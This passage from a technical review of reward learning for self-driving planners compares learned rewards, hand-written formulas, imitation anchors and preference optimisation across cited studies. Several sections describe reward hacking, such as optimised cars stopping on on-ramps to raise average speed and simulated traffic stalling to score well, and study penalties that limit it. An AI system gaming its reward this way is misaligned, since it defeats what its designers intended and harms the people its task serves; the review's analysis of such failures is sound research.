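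The result shows that the policy overfit a small set of rated scenes. It is weaker evidence that the policy exploited a flaw in the formula, because the same formula scored the test sequences, and an exploit that worked in every scene would have raised both the training and test scores. The best run compared plans with eight different intentions in every scene, and its test score fell only modestly after the peak.

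### Stalled agents and blocked ramps

The clearest traffic examples involve hand-written rewards. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that generates the movements of other road users for simulators. It learned from Waymo's recordings, with four hand-written scores for each road user covering safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Someone using the model can then request road users with a high score on any of these.

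All four scores are sums of penalties, so a slower vehicle gets a higher score for speed, and a stopped vehicle gets the highest. The table shows how three versions of the model behaved when the researchers requested a high score for speed. A vehicle counts as nearly stationary if it moves less than 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

| Version | Rise in speed score | Nearly stationary | Speed compared with the recordings |
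|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later, 200,000 steps, original labels | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Final, 200,000 steps, smoother labels | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

Physical measurements show that the early version mostly stopped the traffic, although by the speed score alone it looks about six times as controllable as the final version. A large share of road users would be nearly stationary anyway, and requesting a high speed score from the final version raised that share by only 2.1 percentage points.

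In Lu, Zhu and Wang's table, the later version of the model had already stopped stalling with the original labels. Longer training or another change to the model is therefore a more likely explanation than the smoother labels, which affect the safety and road scores and which they present as a remedy. The model was never trained by reinforcement learning, so the case shows how a score can mislead its designers, but not how a policy finds the flaw.

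Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied an older experiment that does involve reinforcement learning, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes and repeats it. A few self-driving cars help regulate simulated traffic of mostly human drivers. The aim is to reduce total commuting time, but the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. This seems reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic.

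The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps by stopping on them. Suppose that 90 cars on the motorway and 10 on the ramp all move at 10 metres per second because merging slows everyone down. If blocking the ramp lets the 90 cars drive at 20, the average speed rises from 10 to 18, even though the 10 cars on the ramp are stuck there. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the commuting-time penalty after optimisation was about 25 times as large as under the initial policy.

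The true reward can decline suddenly rather than gradually. Gao and colleagues note that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found this in some environments, so a policy that looks fine at one level of optimisation may fail badly at a slightly higher one.

### What a KL penalty or an imitation loss can do

A KL penalty limits how much the policy can exploit an error, but doesn't correct the error. In the three-trajectory example, the near-collision has the highest learned reward, so it becomes more likely than under the reference policy at every value of β. Even at β = 3, its probability is 1.9 percent, nearly double that under the reference policy. The better merge then has a probability of 9.5 percent, so a penalty strong enough to keep the near-collision this rare also prevents almost all of the improvement.

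In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty raised the learned reward a policy could reach at a given KL distance, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds for driving, the penalty's main advantage is convenience, because the developer doesn't have to choose exactly when to stop.

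Unlike a KL penalty, an imitation loss on human recordings can make the near-collision rarer than it is under the reference policy, if people almost never drive that way. But the loss can also conflict with a correct reward, and IRL-VLA's results show how hard it is to set the loss's weight.

### Penalising the states that a policy reaches

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Small changes in these probabilities can add up to a large change in the car's position, as the speed offset did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

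For example, suppose that the reference policy changes the car's speed every half-second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and that the optimised policy adds 0.3 metres per second to each change. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is 0.045 at each step. After eight seconds, the car is on average 4.8 metres per second faster under the optimised policy, and the KL divergence between the two speed distributions is 0.72, or 16 times as large.

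Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. In their definition of reward hacking, a learned or hand-written reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, such as the imitation-trained one. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the policy in the three-trajectory example gets worse even at β = 1.

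They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

ΔJ is the change in average reward from the base policy to the optimised one, σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation. χ² measures the difference between the two occupancy measures. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. If χ² is 100, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations.

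χ² grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy moves to behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. Suppose that a policy always chooses a plan to which the base policy gives a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is then 13.8, while the square root of χ², which the bound uses, is about 1,000.

The guarantee requires a positive correlation, and one rare error can make the correlation negative. In the three-trajectory example, the correlation between learned and true reward is about −0.7, although the reward model scores 99 percent of plans correctly. A developer who estimated the correlation from a sample without any near-collisions would get 1.

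Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on three simulated control problems with hand-written rewards. In the glucose problem, the policy doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward gives too much weight to the insulin's cost. The table shows the median true reward of five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) |
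|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on states and actions was best suited to the glucose problem, where slightly smaller doses add up to dangerous glucose levels. In the traffic problem, the ordinary KL penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement. Each row uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't identify without knowing the true reward. But the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

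The method also takes more computation. A developer can calculate action probabilities directly, but needs an additional network to estimate the difference in occupancy. Tien and colleagues froze a similar network during reinforcement learning, and it failed in their experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues keep training theirs as the policy changes, which may explain why it worked better.

Many driving systems would gain little from switching to an occupancy penalty. If the policy produces one plan per scene and the reward model scores it immediately, no later state depends on the policy, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The choice matters in closed-loop training, where each plan affects the next scene.

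### Fixed safety rules beside the learned score

A fixed rule can remove a dangerous plan completely. If a distance check rejects the near-collision in the three-trajectory example, the optimised policy at β = 0.3 chooses the ordinary merge 84 percent of the time and the better merge 16 percent. The average true reward is then 1.03, slightly above the reference policy's 1.01, and the developer can raise it further by weakening the KL penalty.

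The rule has to reject the plan or multiply its score by zero. If it only subtracts a fixed amount, a plan that the learned reward overrates enough can still get the highest score.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. This objection is weaker for collisions, which are fairly easy to define when the positions of other vehicles are known, than for courtesy. If the reward model overrates a legal but rude manoeuvre, a collision constraint won't stop the policy from adopting it. The policy may also learn to drive right up to a limit. If the constraint requires a gap of 1.5 metres and the learned reward favours smaller gaps, training will push the gap towards exactly 1.5 metres.

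### Stopping on an independent measure

Developers can also track a second measure during training and keep the checkpoint from before that measure starts to fall. The physical checks in Lu, Zhu and Wang's experiments served this purpose with little effort, because stalled vehicles are easy to count. Such a measure detects only the failures it covers, so counting stalled vehicles would not have revealed blocked ramps if the rest of the traffic had kept moving.

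The second measure also has to evaluate driving differently from the reward. Applying the same score to new scenes, as Lu, Huang and colleagues did with RFS, reveals overfitting but not a flaw in the score itself. Blind comparisons by people would reveal more problems, but repeating them for every checkpoint is slow.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also selects for measurement error. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.19 better than it is, on average. To report its performance without this bias, the developer needs tests that they did not use to choose it.

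### Fresh expert labels

New labels correct the reward itself. They do so more efficiently when collected after some optimisation, because the policy then produces the overrated plans more often. In the three-trajectory example, an expert who reviews 100 plans will see about one near-collision from the reference policy, compared with 7 from the policy at β = 1 and 88 at β = 0.3. Collecting plans from the optimised policy is safe in simulation, but not on the road. Once the reward model assigns the near-collision a reward of 0, the same optimisation at β = 0.3 reduces its probability to 0.03 percent.

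Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate how much repeated labelling could help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where β is the constant from their curve. At the distance where a single round reaches its peak, four rounds would multiply the total gain by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This is a calculation rather than an experiment. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. New labels would also not remove the overestimates that come from ordinary noise.

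The estimate may be too optimistic, since 50 rounds of new labels did not fix Tien and colleagues' policy. If a rule-based score or another model replaces the expert to save time, the reward model also learns the replacement's errors.

Experts can also make errors that more labels don't fix. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball, because the people judging it could not tell the difference. Replayed traffic can mislead driving experts in a similar way, and they would then confirm the reward model's error in every round.

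## Learned rewards compared with hand-written rewards and direct use of demonstrations

Developers can avoid the errors of a reward network by computing the reward another way. Reinforcement learning only needs a number for each step or plan, which can come from a formula or from the distance to a recorded human path. Developers can also combine a very simple formula with a little human driving data, or train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each of these methods has worked well enough that a reward network is worth training only if it offers something they don't.

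### A safety formula combined with imitation

Waymo researchers tried an early large-scale version of the first approach. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises the sum of a reinforcement-learning term and a behaviour-cloning term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

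where D is the set of recordings. The reward has only two parts:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here d_car is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, which becomes negative once the car leaves the road. Passing a van at a distance of 40 centimetres incurs a penalty of 0.6 per step, and a gap of more than a metre incurs none. The formula has no terms for lanes, traffic lights or comfort, because the policy is supposed to learn those from the recordings.

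To find hard scenes, Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
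| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

BC-SAC uses a hand-written reward, while MGAIL, a variant of GAIL, learns its training signal from demonstrations through a discriminator. On the hardest scenes, where crashes were most likely, BC-SAC had 38 percent fewer failures than MGAIL. Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often and made more progress, although the difference in failures is about as large as the variation between training runs.

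Lu, Fu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of each policy. BC-SAC clipped other objects and left the road less often than MGAIL. But seven of its failures were collisions after it had strayed into another lane, a fault to expect from a reward with no term for lanes. MGAIL had no such collisions. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, compared with six of MGAIL's, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, so replayed traffic may make BC-SAC look worse than it is.

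### Reinforcement learning without imitation

A team at the carmaker Xiaomi dropped the imitation loss altogether in *DriveZero* (2026), published in September. Its teacher policy receives the exact positions of other road users and starts from random parameters. It trains with PPO in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, on 96 GPUs. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

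The penalty h_t applies to serious safety events, which also end the rollout and set d_t to 1. The car gets the bonus g_t once, when it reaches its goal. The six scores q, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, rule compliance and comfort. Because they are multiplied, a score of 0.2 on one reduces the product to 0.2 even if the other five are perfect. Human recordings supply the starting scenes and the goals, but the policy is never trained to copy the human's path.

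When driving, the policy can also search before it acts. It samples several actions, simulates each a few steps ahead, and adds the value network's estimate of the later rewards. It replaces its most likely action only if another scores better by a set margin. Across three nuPlan test sets, each run with both replayed and reactive traffic, the teacher averages 93.01 without this search and 93.57 with it. It beats a replay of the human's path on all three sets.

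The Xiaomi team then trained a camera-only policy to copy the teacher's trajectories. This policy reaches a PDMS of 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human recordings. However, it uses a learned scorer, trained on rule-based PDM scores, to pick among its proposals.

These are very strong results on rule-based benchmarks, which suit a policy trained on a rule-based reward. The policy also trained in similar traffic, because most background vehicles in training follow the same kind of car-following rule as the benchmark's reactive vehicles. The team trained another version in which copies of the policy control some of the other vehicles. This helped little on nuPlan, but the team uses it for real-world driving because rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. If that is right, the score of 93.57 is weak evidence of how well the policy would merge among human drivers.

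### Common faults in reward formulas

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for hand-written rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Fault | Example in the merge |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A bonus for staying in the lane discourages merging |
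| Ordering that people reject | Waiting forever scores higher than a safe merge |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | Saving a minute is worth a 5 percent chance of a crash |
| Learnable loophole | The car earns an overtaking bonus repeatedly by dropping back and passing again |
| Missing attribute | Forcing the van to brake costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Separate penalties for delay and low speed count the same loss twice |
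| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the weights until one algorithm's policy looks right |
| Incomplete description | The developers don't report the discount factor |

They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Most, and often all, of the reward functions failed the first three checks. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

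By this standard, BC-SAC's one-metre margin is also reward shaping. It seems to have helped, because a reward that penalised only actual collisions and road departures led to more of both. Knox and colleagues accept shaping if developers define it separately from the true reward and give a reason to believe it is safe.

The same checks apply to learned rewards. Measuring agreement with an expert on held-out pairs tests for the second fault. A reward network without a rear camera has a missing attribute. Learning from expert judgements can spare engineers from guessing how much a saved second is worth, but a network trained to reproduce PDMS also reproduces any of its faults.

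### Distance to the human's path as the reward

The recorded human path can also provide the reward. TrajHF did this for single plans. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, compare the human's path with the one that the car actually drives in simulation, so the policy also trains in states that its own mistakes lead to. The labels are the positions and speeds of nuPlan's human drivers:

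$$r_t = 0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\kappa_t}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|v_t - v_t^{H}|}{4}\right)$$

δ_t is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, κ_t is the distance the human covered in that step, and v_t and v_t^H are the two speeds. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. Suppose the car has the right speed but is one metre behind. If the human covered 2 metres in the step, the reward is 0.89. In slow traffic, where the human covered only 0.2 metres, it is 0.43.

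A rollout ends with a penalty of −1 if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives more than twice as fast as the human. Removing the collision rule lowered the score on nuPlan's Val14 test with reactive traffic from 86.5 to 79.1, and removing the road rule lowered it to 78.7.

The reward requires training traffic that doesn't react to the car. If the car merged early and a van braked for it, the human driver's later positions would no longer fit the situation, but the reward would still train the car to follow them. Replayed traffic keeps the recorded path meaningful as a target, at least while the car stays close to it. The trained policy can still drive in reactive traffic, where it scored higher than a replay of the human's path, which scored 82.0.

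### The comparison with AIRL

Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network with four methods. AIRL learns a reward from demonstrations while it trains the policy. "Cloning plus reinforcement learning" alternates the two kinds of update, as BC-SAC does.

| Training method | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive | Test14-Hard, reactive | Test14, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 33.0 |
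| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
| Distance reward | 90.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 87.1 |

This is unusually direct evidence about a learned driving reward because every row uses the same policy architecture. The learned reward did much better than cloning in reactive traffic but much worse than the distance formula.

However, the result depends on how well AIRL was tuned. Canevaro and colleagues tried to stabilise it with label smoothing and a gradient penalty, two techniques from image generation. They tested several discount factors, penalties and batch sizes for the distance reward, but they describe no search over AIRL's settings and gave it the discount factor that worked best for the distance reward. Both methods trained for 100 million steps on nuPlan, although AIRL had needed three times as many steps as the distance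 reward in a simpler highway simulator. The two methods finished close together in that simulator, with 9.3 percent of drives ending in a crash or off the road for AIRL and 7.3 percent for the distance reward. Better tuning of AIRL would probably narrow the 28-point gap on Val14, but it may well not close it.

The two rewards also use different information. The distance formula uses the human's recorded driving in the same scene where the policy is training. AIRL learns a general measure of good driving from all the demonstrations, which is harder, but the resulting reward could score a scene that has no recording.

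Behaviour cloning scores so low that all the alternatives look good beside it. Flow Planner, an imitation-trained planner with a larger network, scores 83.3 on Val14 with reactive traffic and 90.4 with replayed traffic. The policy trained with the distance reward scores about three points higher than Flow Planner in reactive traffic and no higher in replayed traffic, but it is much smaller and more than 15 times as fast. With strong noise added to the controls, it scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while another imitation-trained planner fell to nearly 40.

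The form of the distance reward also matters. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned simulated road users with a plain penalty on distance plus a penalty for collisions. When Canevaro and colleagues used the plain distance for their policy, its reactive score was only 47.6. They attribute this to unstable optimisation. Another possible cause is that a car two metres from the human's path loses 2 points at every step, while a crash loses 1 point once and ends the rollout, so the policy can score higher by crashing. Peng and colleagues started from a pretrained model and don't describe ending rollouts after a crash, which may be why the plain distance worked for them.

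Even the better formula rewards only the choice the recorded driver made. If the driver merged behind the lorry, a policy that safely waits for the next gap gets a low reward. The policy also learns to tailgate if the driver did.

DriveMLP averages 83.6 over its six nuPlan results, about nine points below DriveZero's teacher without search. The test sets appear to be the same, but the teams had very different resources. Canevaro and colleagues used four GPUs, and their reward doesn't directly score rule-following or comfort, which the benchmark does score.

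### Thirty minutes of human driving

Demonstrations can also limit how a policy pursues a very simple reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train a policy by self-play, in which copies of the policy control every road user in the simulator. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

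The third check of Knox and colleagues reveals a problem with this reward. If we ignore the discount and assume that a drive ends in either arrival or a crash, its expected reward is positive whenever the chance of a crash is below 50 percent, so a drive with a 49 percent chance of a crash scores higher than staying put. The reward also does not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road.

To correct this without more reward terms, Cornelisse and colleagues first train an "anchor" policy τ by behaviour cloning on a small set of recordings and freeze it. They then train a new policy from scratch with PPO and add the penalty

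$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[\text{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

The anchor serves as the reference policy, but the new policy doesn't start from it. As with ReCogDrive's imitation term, this order of the KL divergence penalizes the new policy for assigning low probability to any action that is likely under the anchor. The penalty applies in the states that the new policy reaches.

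Training uses 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The table shows tests in which the policy drives among replayed road users. SMART is an imitation-trained model with additional closed-loop training. A drive is successful if the policy reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Method | Demonstrations | At-fault collisions | Off the road | Successful drives |
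|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of recorded driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, and the share of successful drives hardly changed. The anchor improved the policy's driving style more clearly. Without it, the policy rushed to its destination in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with it. The share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. A measure of how closely the driving resembles the recordings rose from 0.680 to 0.725,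 and more demonstrations did not raise it further. SMART had the highest score on this measure, 0.755, but was not the safest.

The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor copies. Self-play also uses road maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. The anchor copies the paths of Waymo's own recording vehicles, which Cornelisse and colleagues treat as human driving. Another Waymo dataset, WOD-E2E, mixes manual and autonomous driving, so it would be worth checking whether a person was driving in these recordings.

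Self-play can also teach recovery manoeuvres that demonstrations rarely show. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a DrivoR planner trained by self-play slows down near the edge of the road and steers back into its lane, while a behaviour-cloned version drifts off. A single example can't show how often this happens.

### Preference pairs without a reward network

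Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward network. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has a known formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Each trajectory τ has an implied reward of β log(π_θ(τ)/π_ref(τ)), up to a constant that cancels when the two trajectories in a pair are compared. Training fits the difference between the two implied rewards to the judge's choices.

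Suppose the reference policy gives a safe merge a probability of 30 percent and a near miss 20 percent, and training changes these to 45 and 10 percent. With β = 1, the implied reward gap is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance that a judge prefers the safe merge. But probabilities of 3 and 0.67 percent would give the same gap and the same loss, even though the policy would then do something else 96 percent of the time. This is probably why PPL failed without behaviour cloning.

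*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a policy that chooses from a fixed list of trajectories. Its labels combine PDMS with distance to the recorded human path, and no human compares trajectories.

1. The policy first learns a target distribution that gives high probability to trajectories with a high PDMS and a small distance from the human's path.
2. It then samples several trajectories for each scene, and the one with the highest target probability becomes the preferred one.
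3. The rejected one must have a low PDMS. Among those, the algorithm picks the trajectory closest to the human's path or, in another version, closest to the preferred trajectory.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy.

The third step creates hard pairs, such as a good merge and one that looks almost the same but clips the van. DriveDPO reaches a PDMS of 90.0, compared with 88.1 for the best imitation-trained planner and 88.0 for the best planner that predicts a score for each trajectory. All three use the same image network. This is some evidence for training the policy directly instead of only learning to score its options, but the planners differ in other ways, and PDMS is both the test metric and part of the training label.

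Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* that strict pairs leave most of the sampled trajectories unused. Their system, EMPlan, instead labels individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable by applying thresholds to a score that again combines NAVSIM's rules with similarity to the human's path.

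### What a reward network adds

The alternatives differ in the labels they need and in how optimisation can go wrong.

| Training signal | Label cost | What it can express | Simulator in training | Exposure to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | No labels, but design work | Anything someone can define and measure | Usually needed | Loopholes and missing terms |
| Distance to the human's path | A recorded drive for each scene | The choice that driver made | Needed, with replayed traffic | Low, but the policy copies the driver's faults |
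| Simple formula with a human anchor | Minutes to hours of driving | The formula and general driving habits | Needed, and very fast | The formula's loopholes, limited by the anchor |
| Preference pairs without a reward network | A judgement for each pair | Anything the judge can assess | Not needed if people label existing plans | Errors in the labels and over-optimisation |
| Reward network with expert labels | Probably thousands of judgements | Anything the judge can assess and the inputs show | Needed for closed-loop training | Errors outside the labelled data |
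| Reward network with rule-based labels | Cheap once the formula exists | The formula | Needed for labels and for closed-loop training | The formula's loopholes and the network's errors |

The distance reward is the hardest to exploit because the human's own path maximises it. However, it scores alternatives only by their distance from that path, regardless of their quality. An expert-trained reward network could score waiting for the next gap as highly as the human's choice, or penalise a merge that is legal but rude.

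A reward network can also score new plans without asking the expert again, while DPO learns only from existing preference pairs, which is a limitation once the policy starts to drive differently. DriveDPO avoids this limitation because a simulator can label new samples, but human labels would mean waiting for new judgements.

These advantages mostly disappear when the network copies a formula, as DriveReward's does, but a copy is still useful where the formula is too slow or unavailable.

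### Missing comparisons

It is unclear whether anyone has compared an expert-trained reward network with these alternatives under equal conditions. The published results leave several specific gaps:

- AIRL and the distance reward need the same tuning effort, with enough training for both to converge.
- A reward network and DPO need to learn from the same human comparisons and start from the same policy.
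- A reward network trained on expert judgements needs a test against a formula like DriveZero's, with the same simulator, traffic and computing budget.
- Thirty minutes of demonstrations need a test against thirty minutes of an expert's time spent comparing plans.

Each test would also need people to judge the driving without knowing which method produced it, because rule-based scores are biased towards methods that optimise similar formulas, and measures of similarity to recordings are biased towards methods that copy the recordings.
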